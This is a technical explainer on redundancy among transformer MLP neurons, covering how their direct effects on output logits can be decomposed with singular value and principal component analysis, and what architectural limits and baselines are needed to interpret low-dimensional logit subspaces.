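# Redundancy in transformer MLP neurons and low-dimensional output logit subspaces

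## How a hidden neuron changes the output scores

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. The network alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in the sequence, with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. An MLP layer consists of hidden units, called neurons, and usually has several times as many neurons as there are dimensions in the vectors passing through the network.

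In some transformers, many MLP neurons change the logits in only a few directions. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) studies a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113. The model has 512 MLP neurons and 113 output logits, and nearly all of the neurons' effect on the logits is along ten directions. This does not imply that most of the neurons are unnecessary, and the reason lies in how a neuron affects the output.

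### From neuron to logit

At each position the transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts out as a representation of the token there. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a layer as reading the stream through one linear projection and writing to it by adding the output of another. The stream changes only by addition, so its final value is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers wrote.

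An MLP layer works in three steps. Write x for the residual stream at one position. A matrix W_in multiplies x and produces one number per neuron. A nonlinear function f then acts on each number separately; a common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Finally a matrix W_out turns the activations back into a vector the size of the residual stream. Leaving out biases (constants that some models add along the way):

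a = f(W_in x)

MLP output = W_out a = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + … + a_n w_n

Here w_i is column i of W_out, the vector that neuron i adds to the residual stream, scaled by its activation a_i. Only a_i depends on the input, so the neuron can change how much of w_i it adds but not the vector itself. Many recent models, including the Llama family, use a gated MLP, where a_i is the product of two linear projections of the residual stream, one of which first passes through the nonlinearity. The neuron's output is still a_i times w_i.

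After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U multiplies the final residual stream and gives the logits. Since the stream is a sum and the multiplication is linear, the logits are a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this out with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP layer and one for the starting vector. Splitting an MLP term by neuron gives

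direct contribution of neuron i = a_i W_U w_i

The vector W_U w_i has one entry per token. Suppose the vocabulary is "cup", "glass" and "dog", and a neuron's W_U w_i is (2, 2, −1). When the neuron's activation is 1.5, it adds 3 to the logits of "cup" and "glass" and subtracts 1.5 from the logit of "dog".

The neuron-logit map, W_L = W_U W_out, is the matrix whose columns are these vectors for all the neurons in a layer. In the modular addition network, it has 113 rows and 512 columns. Because that network has one layer and no normalisation, and the skip connection around its MLP contributes little, W_L times the activations approximately equals the output logits. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) uses the same map, with similar simplifications, for networks trained on modular polynomials.

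"Output direction" can mean either w_i, in the residual stream, or W_U w_i, in logit space. Two neurons can add quite different vectors to the residual stream and still have nearly the same effect on the logits, if the unembedding W_U maps the difference between them to nearly zero.

### What the direct path leaves out

Elhage and colleagues point out that the last MLP layer always has this simple linear effect on the logits. A neuron in an earlier layer also changes the input to every later layer, and W_L doesn't include those indirect effects.

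*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists effects that a direct score misses for attention heads, and these also apply to neurons. Later heads can amplify or cancel what a component wrote, sometimes so strongly that its direct score has the wrong sign. Later MLP layers can turn an output that had no bearing on the answer into one that does, and because that step is nonlinear, no linear readout of the earlier layer will find it. The direct score also misses influence from earlier positions, because the direct path runs only at the position where the model makes its prediction. *ADAG* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the layer-0 neuron contributing most to the correct next token sat at an earlier position more than half the time. Such a neuron can affect the prediction only through attention.

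*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) concludes that if a component works mainly through later layers, multiplying its output by the unembedding picks up a side effect and produces an illusory interpretation. The paper instead follows the component's actual route to the output, for example by applying the matrix of the intervening attention head before the unembedding. The warning seems right for early layers but does not apply to the last MLP layer. For the layers in between, it applies to varying degrees, and we cannot tell how much from the weights alone.

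Even the last layer has one complication. Most transformers normalise the residual stream just before the unembedding. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned weight and bias to each coordinate; RMSNorm, the variant in the Llama models, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square. One can fold everything except the division into W_U beforehand. The division remains, and it rescales all contributions at a position by the same factor:

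contribution after normalisation = a_i W_U w_i / s

This does not affect comparisons between neurons at one position. Comparisons across positions need more care, because s varies. Because s also depends on the combined output of all the components, the contributions are no longer strictly independent. *ACE* (2025) states their independence as a theorem, but the proof omits normalisation.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error from using the recorded value of s. For each attention head of GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 text sequences, they compared the direct contribution to the correct token's logit, computed with the recorded s, with the true direct effect. The true effect is how far the logit moves when the head's output is subtracted from the final residual stream and the normalisation recomputes s. On average, the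 two differed by 49% of the size of the true effect. The difference was zero in a copy of the model that the researchers had fine-tuned to run without normalisation.

A single neuron usually writes much less to the residual stream than an attention head does, but this kind of error need not be smaller relative to the neuron's effect. A neuron that writes along the stream's existing direction changes s in proportion to what it writes. Some neurons in GPT-2 even seem to act mainly by changing s.

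### Which changes to the logits count

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_t = exp(ℓ_t) / (exp(ℓ_1) + exp(ℓ_2) + … + exp(ℓ_V))

Adding a constant c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax numerator and denominator are both multiplied by exp(c), which cancels. The probabilities therefore depend only on differences between logits. The difference ℓ_t − ℓ_s is the logarithm of p_t / p_s, the log-odds of token t against token s. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives the example of "She poured the milk into the", which could plausibly continue with "cup" or "glass". Raising both logits equally doesn't change the odds between the two words, but a much smaller change in their difference can reverse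 which one the model prefers. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, analyze such differences directly, for instance to explain why a model preferred "has" to "have".

The mean of each column in the neuron-logit map therefore has no effect on the probabilities. A neuron whose column is (5, 5, 5) has no direct effect on the prediction, however strongly it fires. The column (2, 2, −1) from the earlier example has a mean of 1, and subtracting that gives (1, 1, −2), which has the same effect on the probabilities. It makes sense to centre every column this way before comparing neurons. With 113 logits, centring leaves 112 dimensions that can affect the prediction.

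Multiplying all the logits by a common factor makes the model more confident if the factor is above one and less confident if it is below one. Unlike a constant shift, the rescaling by s therefore cannot be ignored.

### Rank, singular values and principal components

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of vectors that can be scaled and added to produce all its columns. Suppose four neurons have the centred columns (1, 1, −2), (2, 2, −4), (−1, −1, 2) and (1, −1, 0). The first three lie on a single line and the fourth does not, so the matrix has rank two.

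Trained matrices are hardly ever this neat. Small irregularities in the weights usually push the rank up to the maximum the matrix's shape permits, even when a handful of directions do nearly all the work. The singular value decomposition deals with this by writing the matrix as a sum of simple pieces, largest first:

W_L = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

In each piece, u_k is a pattern over the logits, v_k gives how much each neuron contributes to that pattern, and the singular value σ_k is the pattern's strength. The u_k are orthogonal unit vectors, as are the v_k. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The number of pieces needed to reach a chosen share of that total, such as 99%, is an effective rank, which means little unless the threshold is also given.

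In the modular addition network, ten directions approximate W_L with an error whose norm is below 0.55% of the norm of W_L, or about 0.003% when both norms are squared. Nanda and colleagues chose those directions for their meaning in the task. The top ten directions from a singular value decomposition would do at least as well, because they give the smallest error possible with ten directions.

Principal component analysis is the same decomposition after subtracting an average. If each neuron's column is a point in logit space, the analysis subtracts the average point, and the first principal component is the direction along which the points vary most. The centring above instead subtracts each column's own mean over the tokens.

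A direction with a small singular value can still be important. The squared size of a logit change counts every token in the vocabulary equally, while a prediction usually depends on a few plausible ones. In ten open-weight language models, Xu changed the final state within the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but they altered the prediction several times as much.

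### Three meanings of "redundant"

Neurons have output overlap when they write along the same directions, regardless of which inputs activate them. For example, suppose a network has one input number x and two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), that both add their activation to the same output. They overlap completely, but together they compute the absolute value of x, which no single ReLU neuron can do. Deleting either one makes the output zero for all positive x or all negative x. With more neurons, different thresholds, and both positive and negative weights, that one output can follow almost any curve.

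In *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, Farrugia-Roberts (2023) defines the rank of a network with one hidden layer as the fewest hidden units needed to compute the same function. He notes that the number of outputs does not limit this rank, although it does limit the rank of a matrix. Having only ten output directions therefore does not limit how many neurons a network needs.

Duplicate neurons also have the same input weights and bias. Any two neurons that share these have the same activation a on every input, and together they write a(w_1 + w_2). One neuron with the same input weights and bias and output weights w_1 + w_2 can replace them exactly, even if w_1 and w_2 differ. *DeepAbstract* (2020) proves the same for any two neurons in a layer whose activations agree on every input. *Adaptive Neuron Apoptosis for Accelerating Deep Learning on Large Scale Systems* (2016) shows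 that with ReLU the input weights may be positive multiples of each other, but also that no single neuron closely approximates a general pair. Exact duplicates are rare. In the tanh networks that Farrugia-Roberts studies, weights that permit any exact compression make up a vanishing fraction of all possible weights, though training does not choose weights at random and may end up near these.

Merging duplicate neurons also differs from deleting one of them, which removes half of the pair's contribution to the output. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix et al., 2019) describes a more extreme case, in which every unit has a copy with identical activations and the two copies have output weights ½(θ + b) and ½(θ − b). The weights sum to θ, so the network computes what it did before, but if b is large, removing one copy leaves a large uncancelled term. The paper also constructs the reverse case, in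 which one can freely delete units whose activations are independent of all the others.

Neurons are substitutable when any one of them can be removed with little harm because the others suffice. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them does almost no damage. Removing all six changes the predicted distribution drastically, with a median KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) of 4.99, while removing six random neurons leaves most predictions nearly unchanged. The six neurons are in different layers, so they take different states of the residual stream as input and cannot be merged as duplicates.

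Similar outputs are a poor guide to which components can replace each other. In *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) switched off one attention head at a time in a vision transformer, rescaled another head in the same layer to compensate, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The cosine similarity between the two heads' outputs had almost no rank correlation with the repair (0.0087). The test covered only 12 images and studied attention heads, so it does not show whether the same is true of neurons in language models. It does suggest that inferring that neurons can replace each other from their overlapping outputs needs direct evidence.

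Removing neurons one at a time also won't find a group whose members can substitute for each other, because removing any one of them has little effect while the others remain. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) addresses this by removing the main circuit first, then looking for components that had seemed weak but now have a large effect on the prediction.

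## Finding the shared output directions with principal component analysis

To find out whether the neurons of a layer share output directions, researchers can decompose W_L and check how few components hold most of it. The decomposition is a single call to a linear algebra library, so most of the decisions lie in the preparation. The steps are:

1. Fold the final normalisation into W_U by multiplying its column j by γ_j, the learned weight that the normalisation applies to coordinate j. In a LayerNorm model, also subtract from each neuron's output vector w_i its mean over the coordinates, because LayerNorm will remove that part anyway.
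2. Centre over tokens, by subtracting from each column of the folded W_U its mean over the vocabulary.
3. Multiply by W_out, which gives the centred W_L, and take the singular value decomposition.
4. Read the spectrum (the squared singular values, largest first) and choose a number k of leading components.
5. Project each neuron's column onto those k components, to see which neurons write there and with which sign.

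Xu prepared the unembeddings of ten language models this way. In two Qwen3 models, γ is close to zero in a few coordinates, so the normalisation nearly erases whatever neurons write there, and the raw W_U does not reflect this. One of Xu's main comparisons held in all ten models with the folded matrix, but with the raw matrix it failed in the smallest model, Pythia-70M.

For a large model W_L is unwieldy. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B gives a matrix of 128,256 rows and 14,336 columns. A shortcut is to write the folded and centred unembedding as W = UΣVᵀ, so that

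W_L = U (ΣVᵀ W_out)

The columns of U are orthonormal, so multiplying by U preserves lengths and angles. The matrix in brackets therefore has the same singular values as W_L, but only 4,096 rows. Xu obtains Σ and V from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix WᵀW, which avoids decomposing the tall matrix.

People usually interpret a component by listing the tokens with the highest and lowest entries. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes the same method for a single neuron's column of W_L. Both ends of the list matter because the component's sign is arbitrary. Flipping the signs of u_k and v_k together leaves the matrix unchanged, so which end is positive depends only on the software.

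### A worked example

Take four tokens, A to D, and a residual stream with three dimensions. The rows of W_U are (2, 1, 0.1), (2, −1, −0.1), (−2, 1, −0.1) and (−2, −1, 0.1). Its columns already sum to zero, so centring over tokens changes nothing. Six neurons write as follows:

| Neurons | Output vector w_i | Length of w_i | Effect on logits A, B, C, D | Length of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (2, 2, −2, −2) | 4 |
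| 3 | (−1, 0, 0) | 1 | (−2, −2, 2, 2) | 4 |
| 4 and 5 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 |
| 6 | (0, 0, 5) | 5 | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

The effects lie along three orthogonal directions, so each squared singular value of W_L is the sum of the squared lengths of the effects along one direction. These sums are 16 + 16 + 16 = 48, 4 + 4 = 8, and 1. The first two directions account for 56/57 of the total, or 98.2%.

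Neuron 6 has by far the largest output weights but the least effect on the logits, because W_U multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and the third by only 0.2. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes similar neurons in GPT-2, which write large vectors almost entirely into directions that the unembedding maps close to zero.

Decomposing W_out instead of W_L would reverse this result. The squared singular values would be 25, 3 and 2, and neuron 6 alone would account for 83% of the total. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) similarly points out that principal component analysis of the residual stream ranks directions by their variance, regardless of their effect on the output.

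### What each matrix can show

By itself, W_U describes only how much the readout amplifies each direction. In the example, its squared singular values are 16, 4 and 0.04, whatever the neurons write. Suppose three other neurons replace the six and write (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 20). W_U stays the same, but each neuron now moves the logits by a length of 4 in a direction perpendicular to the others, so W_L has three equal singular values and the neurons share no output direction.

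Structure in W_U can also come from the contexts in which tokens appear. *Probability Signature* (Yao and Xu, 2025) derives how training moves a token's row of the unembedding. The row moves towards the average hidden state over examples where that token is the answer, and away from the average over all examples, weighted by the probability the model gave the token. Tokens that follow similar contexts should therefore end up with similar rows. The derivation also applies to a linear model with no hidden neurons, so a steep spectrum in W_U is not evidence that neurons share directions.

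W_L shows what the neurons can write, but its shape also depends on W_U. Even if six neurons had random output vectors in the residual stream, their columns in W_L would lie mostly along the directions W_U amplifies most. On average, about 20/20.04 (99.8%) of the columns' squared size would lie in the first two directions, more than the 98.2% in the example. A high share in W_L is therefore weak evidence of learned overlap without a comparison to random output vectors sent through the same W_U. In the example, the better evidence is that neurons 1 to 3 have parallel output vectors in the residual stream, as do neurons 4 and 5.

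Measuring what the neurons actually write requires their activations as well as their weights. The simplest way to include activations is to multiply each column of W_L by that neuron's root-mean-square activation on a sample of text. If this is 0.5 for neurons 1 to 3, 4 for neurons 4 and 5, and 1 for neuron 6, the squared sizes along the three directions become 12, 128 and 1, and the second direction, which was minor before, now dominates.

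This scaling does not account for which neurons fire together. When neurons 1 and 3 have equal activations, their contributions cancel exactly, but the scaled columns still include both in full. Decomposing the layer's actual logit contributions, W_L times the activations for each input, accounts for this cancellation. However, neurons that usually cancel then disappear from the result, even though they share a direction.

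*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) describes two neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that help the model track whether a sum is odd or even. Their output vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.997 within the subspace studied, but the neurons push in opposite directions because one of them always has a negative activation, which the gated MLP permits. Someone who looked only at the weights could wrongly conclude that the two neurons do the same thing.

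Compression experiments also provide some evidence that the ranking should use data. Xu removed a fifth of the unembedding's directions in several ways. Removing those with the smallest singular values raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than removing random ones. A method that also accounted for how much the model's states vary along each direction raised the loss less than random removal in all ten models. These experiments concern W_U and final states, but the same reasoning applies to neurons that rank highly by their weights and seldom fire.

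### Centring over neurons

Standard software for principal component analysis subtracts the average neuron from each column by default, which can remove the shared direction. If all six neurons wrote (1, 0, 0), every column would equal the average, and the subtraction would leave a matrix of zeros. The analysis would then find no shared direction, even though all six neurons write the same one.

Centring can also remove only part of a shared direction, which is harder to notice. If the sign of neuron 3 in the example is flipped, so that neurons 1 to 3 all write (1, 0, 0), the uncentred spectrum stays at 48, 8 and 1. Centring over neurons then reduces the squared size along the first direction from 48 to 24, whereas with the original sign it falls only to about 45. Centring therefore removes more of the shared direction when the neurons push the same way along it.

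Centring over tokens does not have this drawback, since it removes only a constant shift of all the logits, which does not change the softmax output. Analyses that use activations can also subtract the average output over inputs, leaving only what varies from one input to the next. This average acts like a bias, and it is reasonable to leave it out when studying how neurons respond to their input, as long as the omission is stated.

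### Measuring how much the neurons share

The explained variance of component k is its share of the total:

σ_k² / (σ_1² + σ_2² + …)

In the example, the shares are 84.2%, 14.0% and 1.8%. Without centring over neurons, these are strictly shares of squared size, not variance, but people use the same name for both.

A threshold on the cumulative share gives an effective rank of 2 at 95% and 3 at 99%. The participation ratio needs no threshold:

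PR = (σ_1² + σ_2² + …)² / (σ_1⁴ + σ_2⁴ + …)

It equals r when r singular values are equal and the rest are zero. In the example, it is 57² / (48² + 8² + 1²), or 1.37. So the matrix has an effective rank of 1.37, 2 or 3, depending on the definition.

On larger matrices, the definitions can give results that differ much more. If one component holds half the squared size and a thousand others share the rest equally, the participation ratio is about 4, while reaching 99% takes 981 components. A low participation ratio shows that a few directions are strong, but the rest may still add up to a significant share.

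Even random matrices have sloping singular value spectra. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares weight matrices from BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the singular values of a large matrix with independent random entries. Some kinds of weight matrices follow the law closely and others depart from it substantially, which the paper treats as a sign of learning. The law doesn't apply directly to W_L, because multiplying by W_U makes the entries depend on each other, so the fair comparison is again with random output vectors multiplied by the real W_U.

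For single neurons there is the overlap score. Let R be a matrix whose k orthonormal columns span the subspace of interest, and let w be the neuron's output vector:

overlap score = ‖Rᵀw‖ / ‖w‖

The score is the length of the projection of the neuron's output vector onto the subspace, divided by the vector's full length. It is 1 if the vector lies entirely in the subspace and 0 if the vector is at right angles to the subspace.

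Feucht and colleagues use this score at layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, with a 16-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream. They found the subspace through training rather than principal component analysis, optimizing it so that copying its contents from one addition problem into another makes the model give the first problem's answer. Of the layer's 14,336 neurons, 28 score above 0.4, a threshold they picked by eye from the distribution of scores.

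A score of 0.4 is too high to be due to chance, even among 14,336 neurons. The squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to one, and for a random direction each has an expected value of 1/d. The squared score therefore averages k/d, and the score itself is about √(k/d), here √(16/4096) = 0.0625. The scores of random directions vary around that value with a standard deviation of only about 0.011.

A neuron at the 0.4 threshold has only 16% of its squared length (0.4²) inside the subspace, so it may well have other functions too. When the researchers switched off every neuron in the layer except the 28, most of the new errors were on problems with two large numbers. They suspect that the threshold left out some neurons that matter for those problems.

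The formula √(k/d) assumes a fixed subspace and uniformly random directions, and either assumption can fail. If the subspace consists of the leading components of W_out itself, it is computed from the same neurons being scored, so even random neurons will score above √(k/d). With Llama's dimensions, a purely random W_out would give scores of about 0.095 on its own top 16 components. In logit space, random output vectors are no longer uniform after multiplication by W_U. Their overlap with the leading directions depends on how strongly W_U amplifies those directions, as it did for the 99.8% above. In small models, the formula itself can give a high chance level, such as 0.82 for two dimensions out of three.

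The overlap score divides by the neuron's length, so short and long columns count equally, whereas long columns have more influence on the spectrum of W_L. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares measures of both kinds for attention heads. One depends only on the angles between two heads' subspaces, and the other gives more weight to directions with large singular values. Over all pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small, the two rankings agree well, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of that fall is a selection effect, since a pair needs to rank high on only one measure to be included. Still, whether a measure counts size can strongly affect which pairs rank highest, and those are the pairs researchers usually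 look at.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also calculated a chance level for two random subspaces, but warned against using it to test significance. Even the pairs of weight matrices that most resembled the random case had a different spread from the one predicted by theory. The same caution seems sensible for neurons. A better baseline would come from other layers, or from neurons in the same layer that are unrelated to the task.

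### Singular vectors as an interpretability method

Researchers were reading singular vectors as lists of tokens before they applied the idea to shared neuron outputs. In work published in 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black decomposed the attention and MLP weights of GPT-2 models, multiplied the singular vectors by the unembedding, and looked at the top tokens. In the later layers of GPT-2 Medium, they judged that 70 to 80% of the leading 50 vectors had a recognisable theme, such as politics or online business, but they found no themes with random matrices. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) uses their method on attention heads.

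Labels made by hand and labels from GPT-3 showed different trends in interpretability from the larger singular values to the smaller ones, so the percentages are rough.

They decomposed W_out before applying the unembedding, unlike in the procedure above. In the six-neuron example, this order ranks neuron 6's direction first. Its token list has A and D at one end and B and C at the other, and it looks as coherent as any other list because ranking the tokens discards the size of the effect. The method can therefore find themes in what a layer writes without showing that they have much effect on the logits.

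In the 2022 work, the first singular vector was usually the least informative, with the most frequent tokens at one end and the least frequent at the other. Brown, who had decomposed the weights of image models, replied that the top direction was less interpretable in those models too. In a network trained on ImageNet photographs, it tended to encode something like fur or hair, a texture common to many classes.

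*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) may show the same effect in the unembeddings of three newer models. The first singular value is 1.9 times the second in GPT-OSS-120B, 3.8 times in Gemma-2-2B and 5.9 times in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Miyashita did not centre over tokens, so the first component includes anything all the rows share, and part of these gaps may have no effect on predictions.

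The top tokens of the first vector in GPT-OSS-120B are punctuation and words like "and" and "the". In Gemma they are fragments spelled with the long s of old printed books. Miyashita infers from this that historical documents had a dominant influence on the matrix. But the published code lists only the tokens at the positive end of each vector. If Gemma's first component runs from frequent to rare tokens, as in GPT-2, these fragments could just be the tokens at the rare end.

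Removing the first component isn't a safe remedy, because it may be the shared direction. It is better to check which tokens are plausible in the contexts of interest. In the six-neuron example, the first component holds 84% of the squared size but raises the logits of A and B equally, so when only those two tokens are plausible, the neurons' effect on the prediction comes from the second component.

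Another reader of the 2022 work pointed out that components with nearly equal singular values are unstable. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of their two vectors within the plane they span gives an equally valid decomposition, so when the values are nearly equal, a little noise in the weights can mix the vectors thoroughly. Millidge and Black's original plot made many values look close together, but a new plot showed that they were reasonably well spaced, so the objection probably mattered little in that case.

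In all ten of Xu's models, the largest singular value in the bottom 5% is within 0.3% of the next one up, so a cut at that point separates directions that hardly differ in strength. When singular values are this close, only the subspace their directions span together has a stable meaning. The cutoff k should therefore be placed at a clear gap in the spectrum, if there is one.

Principal components must also be orthogonal, even if the directions the network has learned are not. Suppose half the neurons write in one direction and half in another, 45 degrees away, all with the same strength. The first component lies midway between the two directions, and the second is at right angles to the first. No neuron writes along either component. The components span the correct plane, but their individual directions are artefacts of the method, so it would be a mistake to interpret each one separately.

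A related objection was that the number of singular vectors with nonzero singular values can't exceed a matrix's rank, while a network may represent more features than that by letting them overlap slightly. Some readers suggested sparse coding, which can find more directions than there are dimensions. The reply was that even if a model's activations represent features this way, its weights may not. Neither side tested this in the exchange.

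*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) later applied the method to attention heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) used it to split GPT-2's MLP matrices into pieces, each pairing a direction to read with a direction to write, and then measured how much each piece contributes directly to a prediction.

In 2022, one reader asked what would happen to the network if every uninterpretable direction were removed. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, instead choose directions for their effect and look at the tokens afterwards. They give every singular direction of the attention and MLP weights a mask between 0 and 1. Training lowers as many masks as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. Where a mask is low, activations from an altered prompt largely replace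 the original ones along that direction. On tasks such as choosing the right pronoun, a small share of the directions was enough to preserve the predictions. Some of these directions consistently favour "he" or "she", and scaling the model's output along them changes which pronoun it predicts.

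## Ruling out low dimension that the architecture or the task forces

The shape of a network or the number of possible answers can force a low rank, regardless of what the neurons have learned. It therefore helps to work out how many output directions were possible, and how concentrated they would be by chance, before treating a small number of them as a finding.

### The width of the residual stream

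The neurons of a layer write into a residual stream of d dimensions, so their output vectors span at most d dimensions. Multiplying by the unembedding can't increase the rank, so W_L also has rank at most d. The 8B model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 14,336 neurons per layer and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of a layer's output vectors can be linearly independent, so at least 10,240 are linear combinations of the rest.

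The count would be the same with random weights, although it sounds like a lot of redundancy. It also doesn't confine the vectors to a few dimensions. If the entries of W_out were independent random numbers, the Marchenko–Pastur law would give a participation ratio of about 3,190, and the largest component would hold only 0.06% of the squared size.

The whole model's logits have the same limit, because they are W_U times a vector of d numbers. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta used this limit to infer a model's width from its outputs alone (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024). They collected next-token distributions for many prompts, converted them to centred log-probabilities, and looked for the point where the singular values drop almost to zero. In Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024, the drop came exactly at the width. For OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, whose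 width is not public, it came between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs would only raise the estimate.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on six open models and estimated the width to within one dimension for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which appeared to have 757 dimensions instead of 768. In 64-bit arithmetic all 768 appeared, but the last dozen or so singular values were much smaller than the others. Even a simple rank measurement can therefore depend on numerical precision.

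In the strict sense, the logits of these trained models fill nearly all the dimensions available to them. A drop at d reflects the architecture, and only concentration well below d could reflect something learned.

### The number of answers

A task with C possible answers sets a limit of its own. Centring the answer logits leaves C − 1 dimensions that can affect the prediction. For a layer of n neurons, with W_L restricted to the answer tokens and centred over them:

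rank of W_L ≤ min(n, d, C − 1)

In a yes-or-no task, the neurons' direct effects on the answer can span only one dimension. Each effect is a single number, how much the neuron raises "yes" relative to "no", so all the neurons must share an output direction. The task therefore forces low dimension in the two-answer transformer discussed later, but not in the modular addition network, whose ten dimensions are far below its limit of 112.

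The same thing can happen by accident in a large language model. If a researcher keeps only the rows of W_L for "yes" and "no", the centred matrix has rank at most one, even if the neurons' full columns have little in common.

A task can use at most C − 1 dimensions, and it may need far fewer. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely next token its correct probability to any precision, however large the vocabulary. For example, if the unembedding rows of 100 answers are spaced evenly around a circle of radius one, a hidden state that points at one answer gives that answer the highest logit. But the neighbouring answers' logits are only 0.2% lower, so the hidden state needs a length of about 2,500 to open a gap of 5. With more dimensions the answers can be further apart, which gives a network a reason to use more than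 two. If the measured dimension is well above two and well below C − 1, the number of answers does not explain it, and the explanation has to come from how the network solves the task.

### The softmax bottleneck

Researchers first studied the width limit as a possible handicap for language models. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) considers a matrix with a row for every context, a column for every token, and the true log-probabilities as entries. A model's logit matrix has rank at most d, and converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts a constant from each row, which changes the rank by at most one. If the true matrix has rank above d + 1, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context, however good its hidden layers are.

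Yang and colleagues suspected, but could not prove, that natural language has a high rank. On Penn Treebank, a small corpus with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the log-probabilities of their ordinary softmax model had rank 400, equal to its embedding size. A model that averaged 15 softmax distributions reached rank 9,981 and predicted the text better. The rank of 400 came from the choice of embedding size, so it does not measure the dimension of English.

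Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck does more harm during training. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient at the logits, g, by W_Uᵀ, so any part of g orthogonal to the columns of W_U never reaches the hidden layers. In several model families, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen3, this removed 95–99% of the norm of g. They also trained two-billion-parameter models with unembeddings of different ranks, and those with lower ranks learned more slowly.

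In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) replied that the missing part of the gradient still trains W_U, and that lowering the rank of the unembedding also changes what the model can output. In a model of 2.26 million parameters, halving the rank of the backward signal alone raised the loss by 0.06, while halving the rank of the unembedding raised it by 0.18. This separates the two effects at a small scale, but it is still an open question whether the bottleneck harms the training of large models.

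The backward step also matters for shared output directions. Leaving out normalisation, the gradient of the loss with respect to a last-layer neuron's output vector w_i is, for one example,

a_i W_Uᵀ g

All the neurons in the layer therefore receive their updates through the same matrix, which passes on more of the error along the directions it amplifies most. This could produce some overlap that the task doesn't require. Neither paper measured whether this happens.

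### Low rank across contexts

The width limit applies to the logits for a single next token. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for low rank in a different matrix. They joined each of about 10,000 text fragments ("histories") to each of another 10,000 ("futures"). Each row of the matrix stands for a history, and each column for a future and a possible next token. The entry is the token's centred logit after the model has read the history followed by the future. To limit the size of the matrix, they used only the 50 most likely tokens for each future, which gives about 500,000 columns.

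They tested OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b, Gemma-1b and Mamba-1.4b. The singular values fell roughly as a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α). For OLMo-7b α was 0.536, and for most of the matrices it was slightly above 0.5. The threshold is 0.5 because the squared singular values fall as i^(−2α), and their sum stays finite as the matrix grows only if 2α is above one. Above the threshold, a fixed number of components can approximate a matrix of any size to any chosen relative accuracy. Below it, high accuracy requires a number of components proportional to the size of the matrix.

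An untrained copy of OLMo-1b had an α of only 0.374, so the architecture alone does not produce this structure. Low-rank approximations of OLMo-1b became much more accurate early in training and then slowly became less accurate.

"Low rank" needs some qualification, because with α at 0.536 the approximation error falls only as the number of components to the power −0.036. In a very large matrix, halving the error would take about 230 million times as many components. Golowich and colleagues also note that α tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows, which matters because 0.536 is already close to the threshold.

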